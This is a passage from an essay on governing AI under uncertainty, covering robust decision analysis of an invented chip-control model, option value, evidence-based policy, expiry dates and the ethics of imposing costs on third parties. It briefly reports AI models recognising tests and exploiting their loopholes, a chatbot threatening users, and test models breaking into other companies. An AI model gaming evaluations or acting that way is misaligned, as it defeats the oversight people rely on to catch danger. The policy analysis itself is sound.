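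Signposts can take a long time to show which future is happening. In one of Bloom's simulations, the river was in severe decline, but a planner who initially gave this a 25 percent chance still wasn't sure of it by 2040.

### Testing a chip control

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that American chip controls can succeed only if they prevent large-scale smuggling and keep China from developing a good substitute for foreign chips. A third uncertainty is how much computing power affects the quality of AI systems. An invented model illustrates how to test a control against all three uncertainties.

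Let 100 units be the computing power that Chinese developers would have without the control. With it, they have only domestic chips (*d*) and smuggled ones (*s*). If each halving of their computing power sets them back by *r* months, the control adds this many months to the American lead:

*r* × log₂(100 / (*d* + *s*)).

With 10 units of domestic chips, 15 of smuggled chips and *r* = 3, Chinese developers have a quarter of what they would otherwise have. That is two halvings, so the control adds six months.

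Suppose *d* could be 10, 30 or 60, *s* could be 5, 15 or 30, and *r* could be 1, 3 or 6. These values make 27 possible futures. The government wants the control to add at least three months. The table shows at how many of the three smuggling levels the control does so.

| Domestic chips | 1 month per halving | 3 months per halving | 6 months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0 | 3 | 3 |
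| 30 units | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 units | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The control succeeds in 12 futures and fails in 15. It usually fails if computing power matters little (1 month per halving) or domestic production reaches 60 units. This rule covers 14 of the 15 failures and only one success. It leaves out smuggling because smuggling rarely decides the outcome within these ranges.

The government can now revise the control. Suppose stricter policing holds smuggling to 5 units, limits on chipmaking machines hold domestic production to 30, and an exemption for hospitals and universities lets another 5 units reach Chinese developers. A separate column lists costs to third parties, in invented units.

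| Policy | Futures in which it adds three months (of 27) | Cost to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 12 | 10 |
| With the exemption | 12 | 6 |
| With stricter policing | 15 | 15 |
| With limits on machines | 16 | 12 |
| With limits on machines and the exemption | 16 | 8 |

The last policy is better than the basic control in both columns. The exemption makes the control slightly weaker in every future, but the control still meets the three-month goal in every future where it would have met it without the exemption. A single score combining months and costs would have depended on an exchange rate between them. With separate columns, a government can set a limit on what outsiders may have to pay and reject any policy that exceeds it.

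None of the revisions helps in the nine futures where computing power matters little. In those futures, the policy burdens third parties and the government still misses its goal, so the government would gain most from learning how much computing power matters.

A serious model would need more detail. Smuggling, for example, depends partly on the policy. Epoch AI notes that tighter controls increased the incentive to smuggle. Relaxing the controls can also hurt other buyers. The Institute for Progress estimates that if memory chips are in fixed supply, making 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s.

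Published estimates usually vary the policy much more than their assumptions about the future. IFP calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports there, but less than 4 times as much if it allowed sales of one fairly powerful chip, the B30A. Under the most permissive export policy, China would obtain slightly more than the United States. The figure of 31 assumes no smuggling. A robust analysis would test each of these policies with low, medium and high smuggling.

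The government could also prepare changes in advance. For instance, if Chinese factories reached 50 units, it could drop the parts of the control that burden outsiders most. Smuggling is a poor signpost because officials often learn of it late. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal against chip smuggling, describes two people charged in August 2025 over shipments that allegedly began in October 2022. Resale prices in China might give an earlier warning, because they should fall when more smuggled chips arrive.

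### Proposals to use the method for AI

In December 2025, Paz proposed that governments simulate AI rules before adopting them, to see how companies might adapt. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and setting concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

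*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each participant would state what would make it act, how it would act, and with what resources. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts between plans before a crisis. Mengesha acknowledges that badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which damage credibility, or go off late, which lets harm build up.

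The most developed attempt so far is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected scenarios for four kinds of crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gave eight combinations. They then rated how well various government capabilities would work in each scenario, and separately scored side effects on others.

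Most of the decision rules the team tried produced nearly the same priorities, with coordination inside government and joint action between countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured restricting the deployment of AI systems. If the rules' agreement holds up, a government could start preparing before it settles how cautious to be. But the team itself did the ratings, covering only 13 of 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. It also judged scenarios by hand instead of simulating them, and studied responses to a crisis rather than measures such as a pause or chip controls.

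Other work covers parts of the method. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Such exercises can show how people would react, which a simulation may miss, but they explore one future in depth. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) covers a wider range of possibilities, using generative AI because the analysis would otherwise be too expensive. Nobody seems to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of an AI pause or chip control.

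### Objections to the method

The results depend on which futures the analysts include. In the chip example, someone who finds it implausible that computing power matters so little could drop those nine futures, and the control's failure rate would fall from 56 percent to 33 percent. Neither figure is a probability, although readers can easily mistake it for one. The failure condition is more informative because it identifies the circumstances to worry about, even when people disagree about how likely those circumstances are.

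Real lists of scenarios can be badly unbalanced. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs. They propose choosing in advance which features will vary, then covering every combination. This makes the bias easier to see, but somebody still has to choose the features.

A second objection is that models of AI progress are weak. Sarma and colleagues report that few independent models exist, that hardly anyone has systematically checked them, and that some estimates they rely on span several orders of magnitude. Supporters can reply that Robust Decision Making can use several rival models instead of one accurate one. That helps only if at least one of them contains the mechanism that turns out to matter. If every model left out a cause of failure, as most Channel Tunnel forecasts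 left out low-cost airlines, running them more times would not reveal it.

A large number of runs can also make an analysis look better supported than it is. Using ten values for each uncertainty instead of three would give the chip model 1,000 futures but no new information about China. The 23,508 Colorado futures deserved more trust because they drew on records of the river and on a model that the river's managers already used for planning.

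The last objection is that robustness favours timid policies. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes decisions based on the worst case as often too conservative. A modest goal is also easier to reach in many futures. The basic chip control succeeds in 21 of the 27 futures if the government wants one extra month, but in only 7 if it wants six.

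Robust policies can be ambitious, however. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published components. They found the best emissions policy for each version, then tested every policy in every version. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy with the best average result.

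The robust policy was bolder because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result depends heavily on including them. An analysis of AI would similarly favour strong restrictions if its worst futures were catastrophes that restrictions could prevent rather than cause.

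## Should a government wait for better evidence before it acts?

Signposts, triggers and robust policies all rely on a government learning more later. If that will happen anyway, the government could also do nothing until then. Whether that is wise depends on what it loses by waiting and whether waiting brings any evidence.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* was one of two papers that brought the idea into environmental economics in 1974. It compared developing a natural area now with leaving it alone for the time being. People can still build on a wilderness later if they leave it alone now, but they can't restore it after building, even if they come to value it. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value that an ordinary forecast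 of costs and benefits omits.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the average leaves out their ability to react to what they learn.

Getting better evidence before acting can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. A government thinks an AI measure has a 40 percent chance of a net effect of +40 and a 60 percent chance of −30. The expected net effect is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 30 = −2, so a government that had to decide today should reject the measure. If the government could first find out whether the measure helps or harms, it would adopt it only in the good case, and the expected value would be 0.4 × 40 = 16.

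Waiting may also reduce the benefit, or the chance to act may pass. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a measure that is more likely to help.

| What the government does | 40% chance that the measure helps | 60% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts now | −2 | 12 |
| Learns the sign first, and waiting costs nothing | 16 | 24 |
| Learns the sign first, but the benefit shrinks to a quarter | 4 | 6 |
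| Waits until the chance to act has passed | 0 | 0 |

If a measure has a 40 percent chance of helping, waiting is never worse than acting now. If the chance is 60 percent, acting now is better when waiting would lose more than half of the benefit, even though the measure could still easily do harm.

These figures apply only if the evidence settles the matter. Suppose instead that a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. With the original odds, a government that followed the study would expect 0.32 × 40 − 0.12 × 30 = 9.2 if the benefit stayed the same while it waited. If the benefit shrank to a quarter, it would expect 0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 30 = −0.4, and the study would be useless. So a government should ask for evidence only if it will be accurate enough and early enough to change the decision.

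### When waiting can't be undone either

The wilderness example favours waiting because only one of the two choices is permanent. The contrast is rarely so clear in AI policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the benefits a government gives up and the money it spends on a policy may both be impossible to recover.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies, so a government that waits may permanently lose the chance to control that model. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous system is just as hard to take back. But restrictions can have permanent effects too. Lifting a pause doesn't bring back patients who died during it, and the United States couldn't win back Nvidia's Chinese customers just by relaxing its chip controls. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was much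 easier to reverse, since most users had the model back after 19 days. The value of keeping options open therefore supports some restrictions and counts against others, so it doesn't settle whether a government should pause.

The argument for waiting also depends on where the evidence comes from. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. This assumption fits some questions about AI, such as how fast Chinese chip factories improve. It doesn't fit the question of how companies would behave during a pause, which a government can't fully answer without trying one. If a government learns mainly by acting, waiting has a downside and may teach it very little.

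The 1974 results hold for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have argued about whether they also hold when a government can choose how much to do, as with a slowdown. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that they hold more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. He recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time the effects are obvious, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

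The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which mistake is worse.

Waiting may not bring good evidence. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may release a system without noticing what it can do. AI companies hold much of the remaining evidence and can choose what to publish.

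The dilemma is less severe if a government can correct its mistakes. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments get more than one attempt at regulating AI and should expect to revise their rules. But they acknowledge that institutions tend to prefer stability, so rules often persist after the evidence has changed.

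### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. He said policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Several of the state's members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024), a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. He opposed the California bill and, according to Fortune (2024), conceded that he has a bias as a venture capitalist. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't share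 his financial interest, reach a similar conclusion. They think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which they consider meaningless because there is no past data to check them against.

The best reason to wait is that rules about poorly understood technologies often miss their target. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Changing the limit would have required a new law.

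Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for more of it will overlook some dangers. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Effects on society are harder to measure than test scores. Technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers who produce the evidence. A record without accidents can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

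They also compare the debate with earlier ones about tobacco and climate change, in which companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They print statements about all three issues side by side and challenge readers to tell them apart. The resemblance shows that people can use calls for evidence to stall, but it doesn't show that AI is a similar case. By the mid-1960s the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas for many of the worst AI risks the evidence is still missing. Historians of regulatory delay also tend to leave out warnings that proved exaggerated, such as the fears about recombinant DNA.

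Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, much as labeling requirements do for food companies. Weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registering advanced systems with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United States and Britain had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

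Companies may not produce this evidence on their own. Lawyers often advise staff not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A duty to document risks would remove this incentive to stay silent.

Casper and colleagues aim much of their criticism at the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They call these proposals unworkably vague, and object that five of the group had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. But the two groups agree on a lot. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group wrote that governments should not do nothing while evidence is missing. They recommended rewarding companies for testing models before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, monitoring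 harm after release, and protecting outside researchers from lawsuits and bans.

Neither group's argument settles whether to pause AI development, which is a substantive and highly committal rule. The groups disagree more about what should count as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. This seems right, because otherwise a government could never act to prevent the first catastrophe. It also means that a demand for "evidence" leaves open how much weight to give a forecast, which is what most people on the two sides are arguing about.

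### Acting and learning at the same time

A government can also make a measure easy to reverse. Suppose the invented measure takes effect at once with an expiry date. If it proves harmful, the government lets it lapse after a third of the harm has occurred. The expected value is then 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10. That is less than the 16 from waiting if the benefit stays the same, but more than the 4 from waiting if the benefit shrinks.

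Capability triggers delay a measure until an AI system can do something specified, such as help a novice build a biological weapon. People who disagree about whether or when that will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that public bodies set triggers that automatically tighten access to a system or suspend it, and review them every three or six months, but it does not test the idea.

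A trigger depends on a reliable measurement. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a trigger based on that test may never go off. Triggers based on real incidents, such as an AI system breaking into another company, are harder for a model to evade, but they go off only after someone has been harmed. Someone must also be willing to stop when the result is bad, as with the safety tests in Bostrom's model.

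### An entry fee and a hard limit

Companies usually learn about a new technology's dangers before the government does, and may not report them truthfully. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule with the best worst case, as maximin does, when the regulator doesn't know what a company will learn or how quickly. In the model, development can't be reversed, and the company always wants to take it at least as far as the regulator does, because the company bears less of the harm or minds risk less.

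In an invented example, a company can take one more step in developing a system. If the system is safe, the step is worth 10 to both the company and the regulator. If it is dangerous, the company loses 10 but society loses 50. The company wants to continue as long as it thinks the chance of danger is below 50 percent, while a regulator with the same information would continue only below about 17 percent. At 10 percent both would continue, but at 30 percent only the company would. The regulator sees only that the company wants to continue, and can't tell whether its estimate is 10 percent or 30 percent.

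The best rule in the model has two parts. The company pays a fixed fee to start, and it may then develop the technology up to a hard limit without paying more. Each part has a purpose:

- The fee equals what the company would expect to gain by going all the way to the limit if it learned nothing on the way. Learning can only improve the company's prospects, since it can stop if the news is bad, so it is always willing to pay.
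- Further steps cost nothing extra, so the fee doesn't distort the decision to stop. If the company stops early because of bad news, the regulator would have wanted that too.
- The limit protects against a company that is only mildly optimistic. Each step without a disaster can make it slightly more confident, and it may keep going while the danger stays far above what the regulator would accept.

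Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit on development, the regulator's worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Many other rules, including a tax that grows steadily with development, have this weakness. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the limit at the level where the combined expected gain of the company and the regulator is largest, given what both know at the start.

The limit doesn't have to be permanent. If the regulator also learns, it should raise or lower the limit, but only when its own beliefs change, not when the company says it has become more confident. A regulator with more expertise can therefore safely allow more development, which is a good argument for funding government testing.

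Even if the company has discovered that the technology is safe, the limit stops it until the regulator finds out. The model includes only one company and no foreign rivals, so it leaves out displacement. A regulator also needs some measure of how far development has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computing power used in training, but a limit on that can become outdated quickly as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

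### Preparing powers before using them

Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, 2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. They assume that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that building the capacity for it takes years. If AI progress stalls, the government has mostly wasted some money. If it continues, the government has staff, information and legal powers that it could not have assembled quickly.

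Their proposals include reports to the government on the most advanced models, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security against the theft of models, and higher pay for government experts. Regulators, rather than legislators, would define which models a law covers, so that the definition could keep up with the technology. Such measures can place very little burden on companies. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule that the US government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

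This lets a government prepare for a pause without deciding on one, and people who disagree about a pause could both support it. Winter and Bullock consider a treaty banning advanced AI development a bad idea, but argue that supporters of such a treaty should want these measures too. However, the proposal assumes that a clear warning will come in time to act on it. Someone who expects a catastrophe with little warning, or who thinks present systems are already too dangerous, will see holding off on regulation as the risky choice.

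Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, partly because the American government seemed to them to be misusing such powers in a dispute with Anthropic. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued two months after their essay, gives some support to both the plan and the objection. The government had no prepared procedure and used export law, and even Americans lost access. Better preparation might have produced a narrower order, but it might also have made such orders easier and more frequent.

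Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think governments will probably not agree on binding rules until something goes badly wrong. They point to nuclear safety, where binding rules followed Chernobyl. They recommend preparing internationally now by drafting treaties, agreeing on which events would trigger emergency decisions, and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in responding. Their case studies suggest that crisis responses work best when the institutions already exist.

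### Do such designs work?

Laws with expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times until they lapsed in 2020. Starting in 1976, about three dozen American states passed laws that would close government agencies automatically unless legislators renewed them. Roughly a dozen states later dropped or suspended the system, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

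Some of the renewals were probably justified, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that legislators ignored the evidence. But an expiry date is worth much less if they also renew harmful measures. In the invented example, the expiry date raised the expected value of acting now from −2 to 10. If the government renewed the measure half the time when it was harmful, that value would fall to 4, which is no better than waiting while the benefit shrinks.

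A law can also expire before the evidence arrives. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years. A study for the Justice Department that year found it was too early to judge the ban's full effect, partly because people could keep the large magazines they already owned. A useful expiry date therefore leaves enough time for the evidence to arrive, and someone has to start collecting it when the law takes effect.

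The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, worked well. It required regular scientific reviews and allowed the parties to tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. The original text would have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end production of these chemicals almost completely in rich countries by 1996. Conditions were favourable, because chemical companies were developing substitutes and scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, whereas nobody can yet measure AI risk as well.

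Regulatory sandboxes let companies try a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016, and by 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some version of a sandbox, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes is about fundraising. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that companies entering the British sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards than comparable companies that did not, apparently because investors trusted them more. This shows that sandboxes can help young companies, but not that customers were safer or that regulators wrote better rules.

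A trial programme in Utah may have influenced a state law. In 2024 the state set up an office for AI policy, which chose mental-health chatbots as its first subject and worked with companies that wanted to offer them. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they do with users' data.

Sandboxes would be harder to use for the most advanced systems. Most sandboxes limit the number of customers, which contains the harm if a product gives bad advice. The OpenAI models that broke into other companies had no customers at the time because they were still being tested. To contain such systems, a sandbox would have to cover the developer's own laboratory.

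## When may a government impose costs on people who gain nothing from a measure?

Better evidence can show whether a measure does more good than harm overall, but not whether a government may take something from one group to protect another. American chip controls cost suppliers and foreign data-centre operators money, and some patients could die because of a long delay in AI development. Economists and philosophers have proposed several tests for when such losses are acceptable, and the tests often give conflicting results.

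### Winners who could pay

The strictest test in economics, proposed by Vilfredo Pareto, is that a measure must make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Almost no government measure passes, because a single loser is enough to fail it. A measure that costs third parties money and gives them nothing fails unless somebody makes up their losses.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which underlies most cost-benefit analysis today. A measure passes if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a measure gives one group 100 units and costs another group 30. The winners could hand over 30 and keep 70, so the measure passes even if they hand over nothing.

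The Kaldor-Hicks test approves a measure if the winners could compensate the losers, but compensation that is never paid doesn't help the losers. The test also measures gains and losses by what people would pay, and poor people can't pay much. In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can approve a change and then approve reversing it, because the first change alters incomes and prices, which affect what each side could pay.

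Defenders of the test reply that governments adopt many measures, so people who lose from one will gain from another, and that taxes and benefits help the poor more cheaply than adjusting every regulation. This is a fair defence for citizens, but a much weaker one for a Malaysian data-centre operator, who is outside the American tax system and may not gain from the next American measure either.

When one group loses exactly what another gains, analysts call it a transfer, and it cancels out in the total. Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington research organisation, gives the example of a 2019 proposal to restrict who could receive food aid in the United States. The official analysis showed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the government.

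### Counting a poor person's loss for more

One remedy is to give more weight to a dollar when it belongs to someone with a low income. In November 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allowed American agencies to do this when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. The weights depend on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which economists call the elasticity of marginal utility. OMB recommended a value of 1.4, which makes a dollar worth 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as much to someone with half the income. Prioritarian weighting has a similar effect, but it also gives people extra priority for being badly off, whereas OMB's weights reflect only how much good a dollar does.

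Suppose the people who lose 30 units in the example have a third of the winners' income. The table shows how much their loss counts at different elasticities.

| Elasticity | Weight on the losers' money | Weighted loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 30 | +70 |
| 1 | 3 | 90 | +10 |
| 1.3 | 4.2 | 125 | −25 |
| 1.4 | 4.7 | 140 | −40 |

The verdict reverses at an elasticity of about 1.1, well within the range economists argue about. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guidance, used 1.3, which gives the same verdict as OMB's figure.

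OMB still required agencies to show the unweighted result, and it told them not to rely mainly on weighted figures if these were less informative (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). This did not satisfy critics such as Cordes, one of the economists who reviewed the draft for OMB. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), he objects that a single weighted total blends two separate questions, whether a rule is efficient and whether it is fair. He also thinks the claim that a dollar means less to a richer person rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, especially when it compares different people. He would rather show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians.

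It can be hard to tell who will bear the cost of a measure. A rule that makes producers cut carbon emissions may lower their workers' wages or raise their customers' prices, and Cordes points out that analysts have to work out which. Limits on AI raise the same problem. If cloud companies pass on the cost of a licence, it may fall on small businesses that have never heard of the rule.

The 2023 guidance lasted about a year. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025, and OMB went back to the 2003 version in February. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text of the companion guidance on government spending. The economist Kip Viscusi, another of the reviewers, writes in his account of the episode that the weights were so unpopular that a centrist Democratic government would probably have dropped them too.

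American practice has since moved further from weighing both sides. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of certain air pollution rules while it looked for better methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). It argued that the old figures overstated how certain the science was. The agency may be right, but counting costs in dollars and leaving benefits unpriced makes nearly any precaution look bad. An AI restriction would have the same problem, since the accidents it prevents are even harder to price.

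### Whose losses count

Under the 2003 circular, now in force again, agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version let them include effects on foreigners living abroad in some cases. OMB reasoned that such effects often reach Americans indirectly, as happened when China responded to American controls with its own restrictions on metals.

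Britain's Green Book measures value to UK society, so its main total normally leaves out losses abroad. The EU treaty requires the Union to take account of development goals in policies likely to affect poorer countries, and the European Commission asks officials in its guidelines to look at those effects. Officials usually describe these effects without including them in a total.

These conventions can decide the result. Suppose an export control is worth 100 to people at home and costs 60 at home and 60 abroad. The domestic total is +40 and the worldwide total is −20. As a compromise, Cordes suggests asking how much a country's own citizens would pay to help foreigners. He thinks Americans value a dollar of benefit to a foreigner at less than a dollar. In this example, the control has a net benefit if that value is below 67 cents.

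A government has special duties to its own citizens, which can explain why it spends less on foreign hospitals than on domestic ones. Those duties are a weaker justification for harming foreigners. Similarly, a parent may feed their own children first but may not take food from the neighbours' children to do it. An analysis that leaves out foreign losses is therefore easier to defend for a spending programme than for an export control.

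People who don't exist yet raise a similar question. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future already have some rights, though weaker ones than people alive now have, and that respecting those rights should still be a priority.

### Justifying a measure to each person

Cost-benefit analysis, with or without weights, adds up gains and losses across people, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues against this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment has fallen on a man in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him now, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him no matter how many people are watching.

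Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it, and people may object only on their own behalf. A government would therefore compare the strongest individual objections on each side. A measure worth $10 each to 10 million people that cost 1,000 factory workers $50,000 each would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, because its total gains of $100 million would exceed its losses of $50 million. But a worker's objection to losing $50,000 is much stronger than anyone's objection to missing out on $10.

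Most measures on AI change people's chances of harm, so it matters whether people's objections are judged before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of 10 million people $100 and prevent one death. If objections are judged afterward, the person who would have died has a stronger objection than anyone who lost $100, so the government must adopt the rule, even though it costs $1 billion in total. Beforehand, though, each person would be paying $100 to remove a 1 in 10 million risk of death, and most would refuse.

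In his book, Scanlon mostly judged policies by their outcomes. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends judging them beforehand, by comparing what each person can expect from each policy. This makes sense of many ordinary practices. For example, parents can accept a vaccine that lowers every child's risk, although it will seriously hurt a few children whom nobody can identify in advance.

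It also has odd consequences. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case by the philosopher Kowalczyk in which three people are inside suitcases and none of them knows which. Pushing the one suitcase that is on a bridge will kill the person inside and save the other two. The push lowers each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three would vote for it. Yet if a luggage label showed who was on the bridge, that person would object, and the same push would become hard to justify under this view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticises views like Frick's for giving weight to irrelevant information about identity. Under such views, an official could weaken the objections to a delay in medical AI just by not finding out which patients it will hurt. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people end up suffering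 and the risks they lived under.

Under these views, measures that protect one group at the expense of another are particularly hard to justify. Measures against a worldwide catastrophe are much easier to justify, because the people who bear the costs also benefit. The economist Charles Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000. At that value, lowering the chance of imminent death by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 to someone with 40 years left. A worker who lost a few months' pay to a measure that really did this would be better off. If the measure only lengthened one country's lead over another, a worker in the second country might gain nothing.

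### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen, a view philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver is hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide. The only path is narrow, and someone on it can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run over the one to save the five, but may let one person drown while saving five others. To explain the case fully, the doctrine must be combined with the claim that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for helping them by the same amount.

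By this standard, forbidding a hospital to buy chips is different from not giving it money for them. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that the distinction makes little sense for governments, because a government is always choosing between sets of rules, even when it leaves something legal. They have a point about laws in general, but it still seems worse for a government to destroy someone's livelihood than to fail to rescue it, and courts treat the two differently.

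Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* studies a case between doing harm and allowing it, in which people let themselves do harm, for example by failing to stop something they started earlier. A government would be in that position if it funded or approved an AI system and then did nothing as the system caused damage.

### The paralysis argument

Taken strictly, the doctrine seems to forbid almost everything. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) reach this conclusion in *The Paralysis Argument*, using the example of a trip to buy milk.

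1. Driving to the shop slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born.
2. The driver is then partly responsible for everything that person does. An American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one new motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Meanwhile, other crashes won't happen, because the people who would have caused them were never born.
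3. These effects grow with each generation until they dwarf anything the driver could foresee. The driver has no reason to expect more harm than good from them, or the reverse.
4. But harms count for more than benefits, and causing harm is worse than allowing it. Staying at home allows whatever happens. Driving causes it.
5. So people should do as little as possible.

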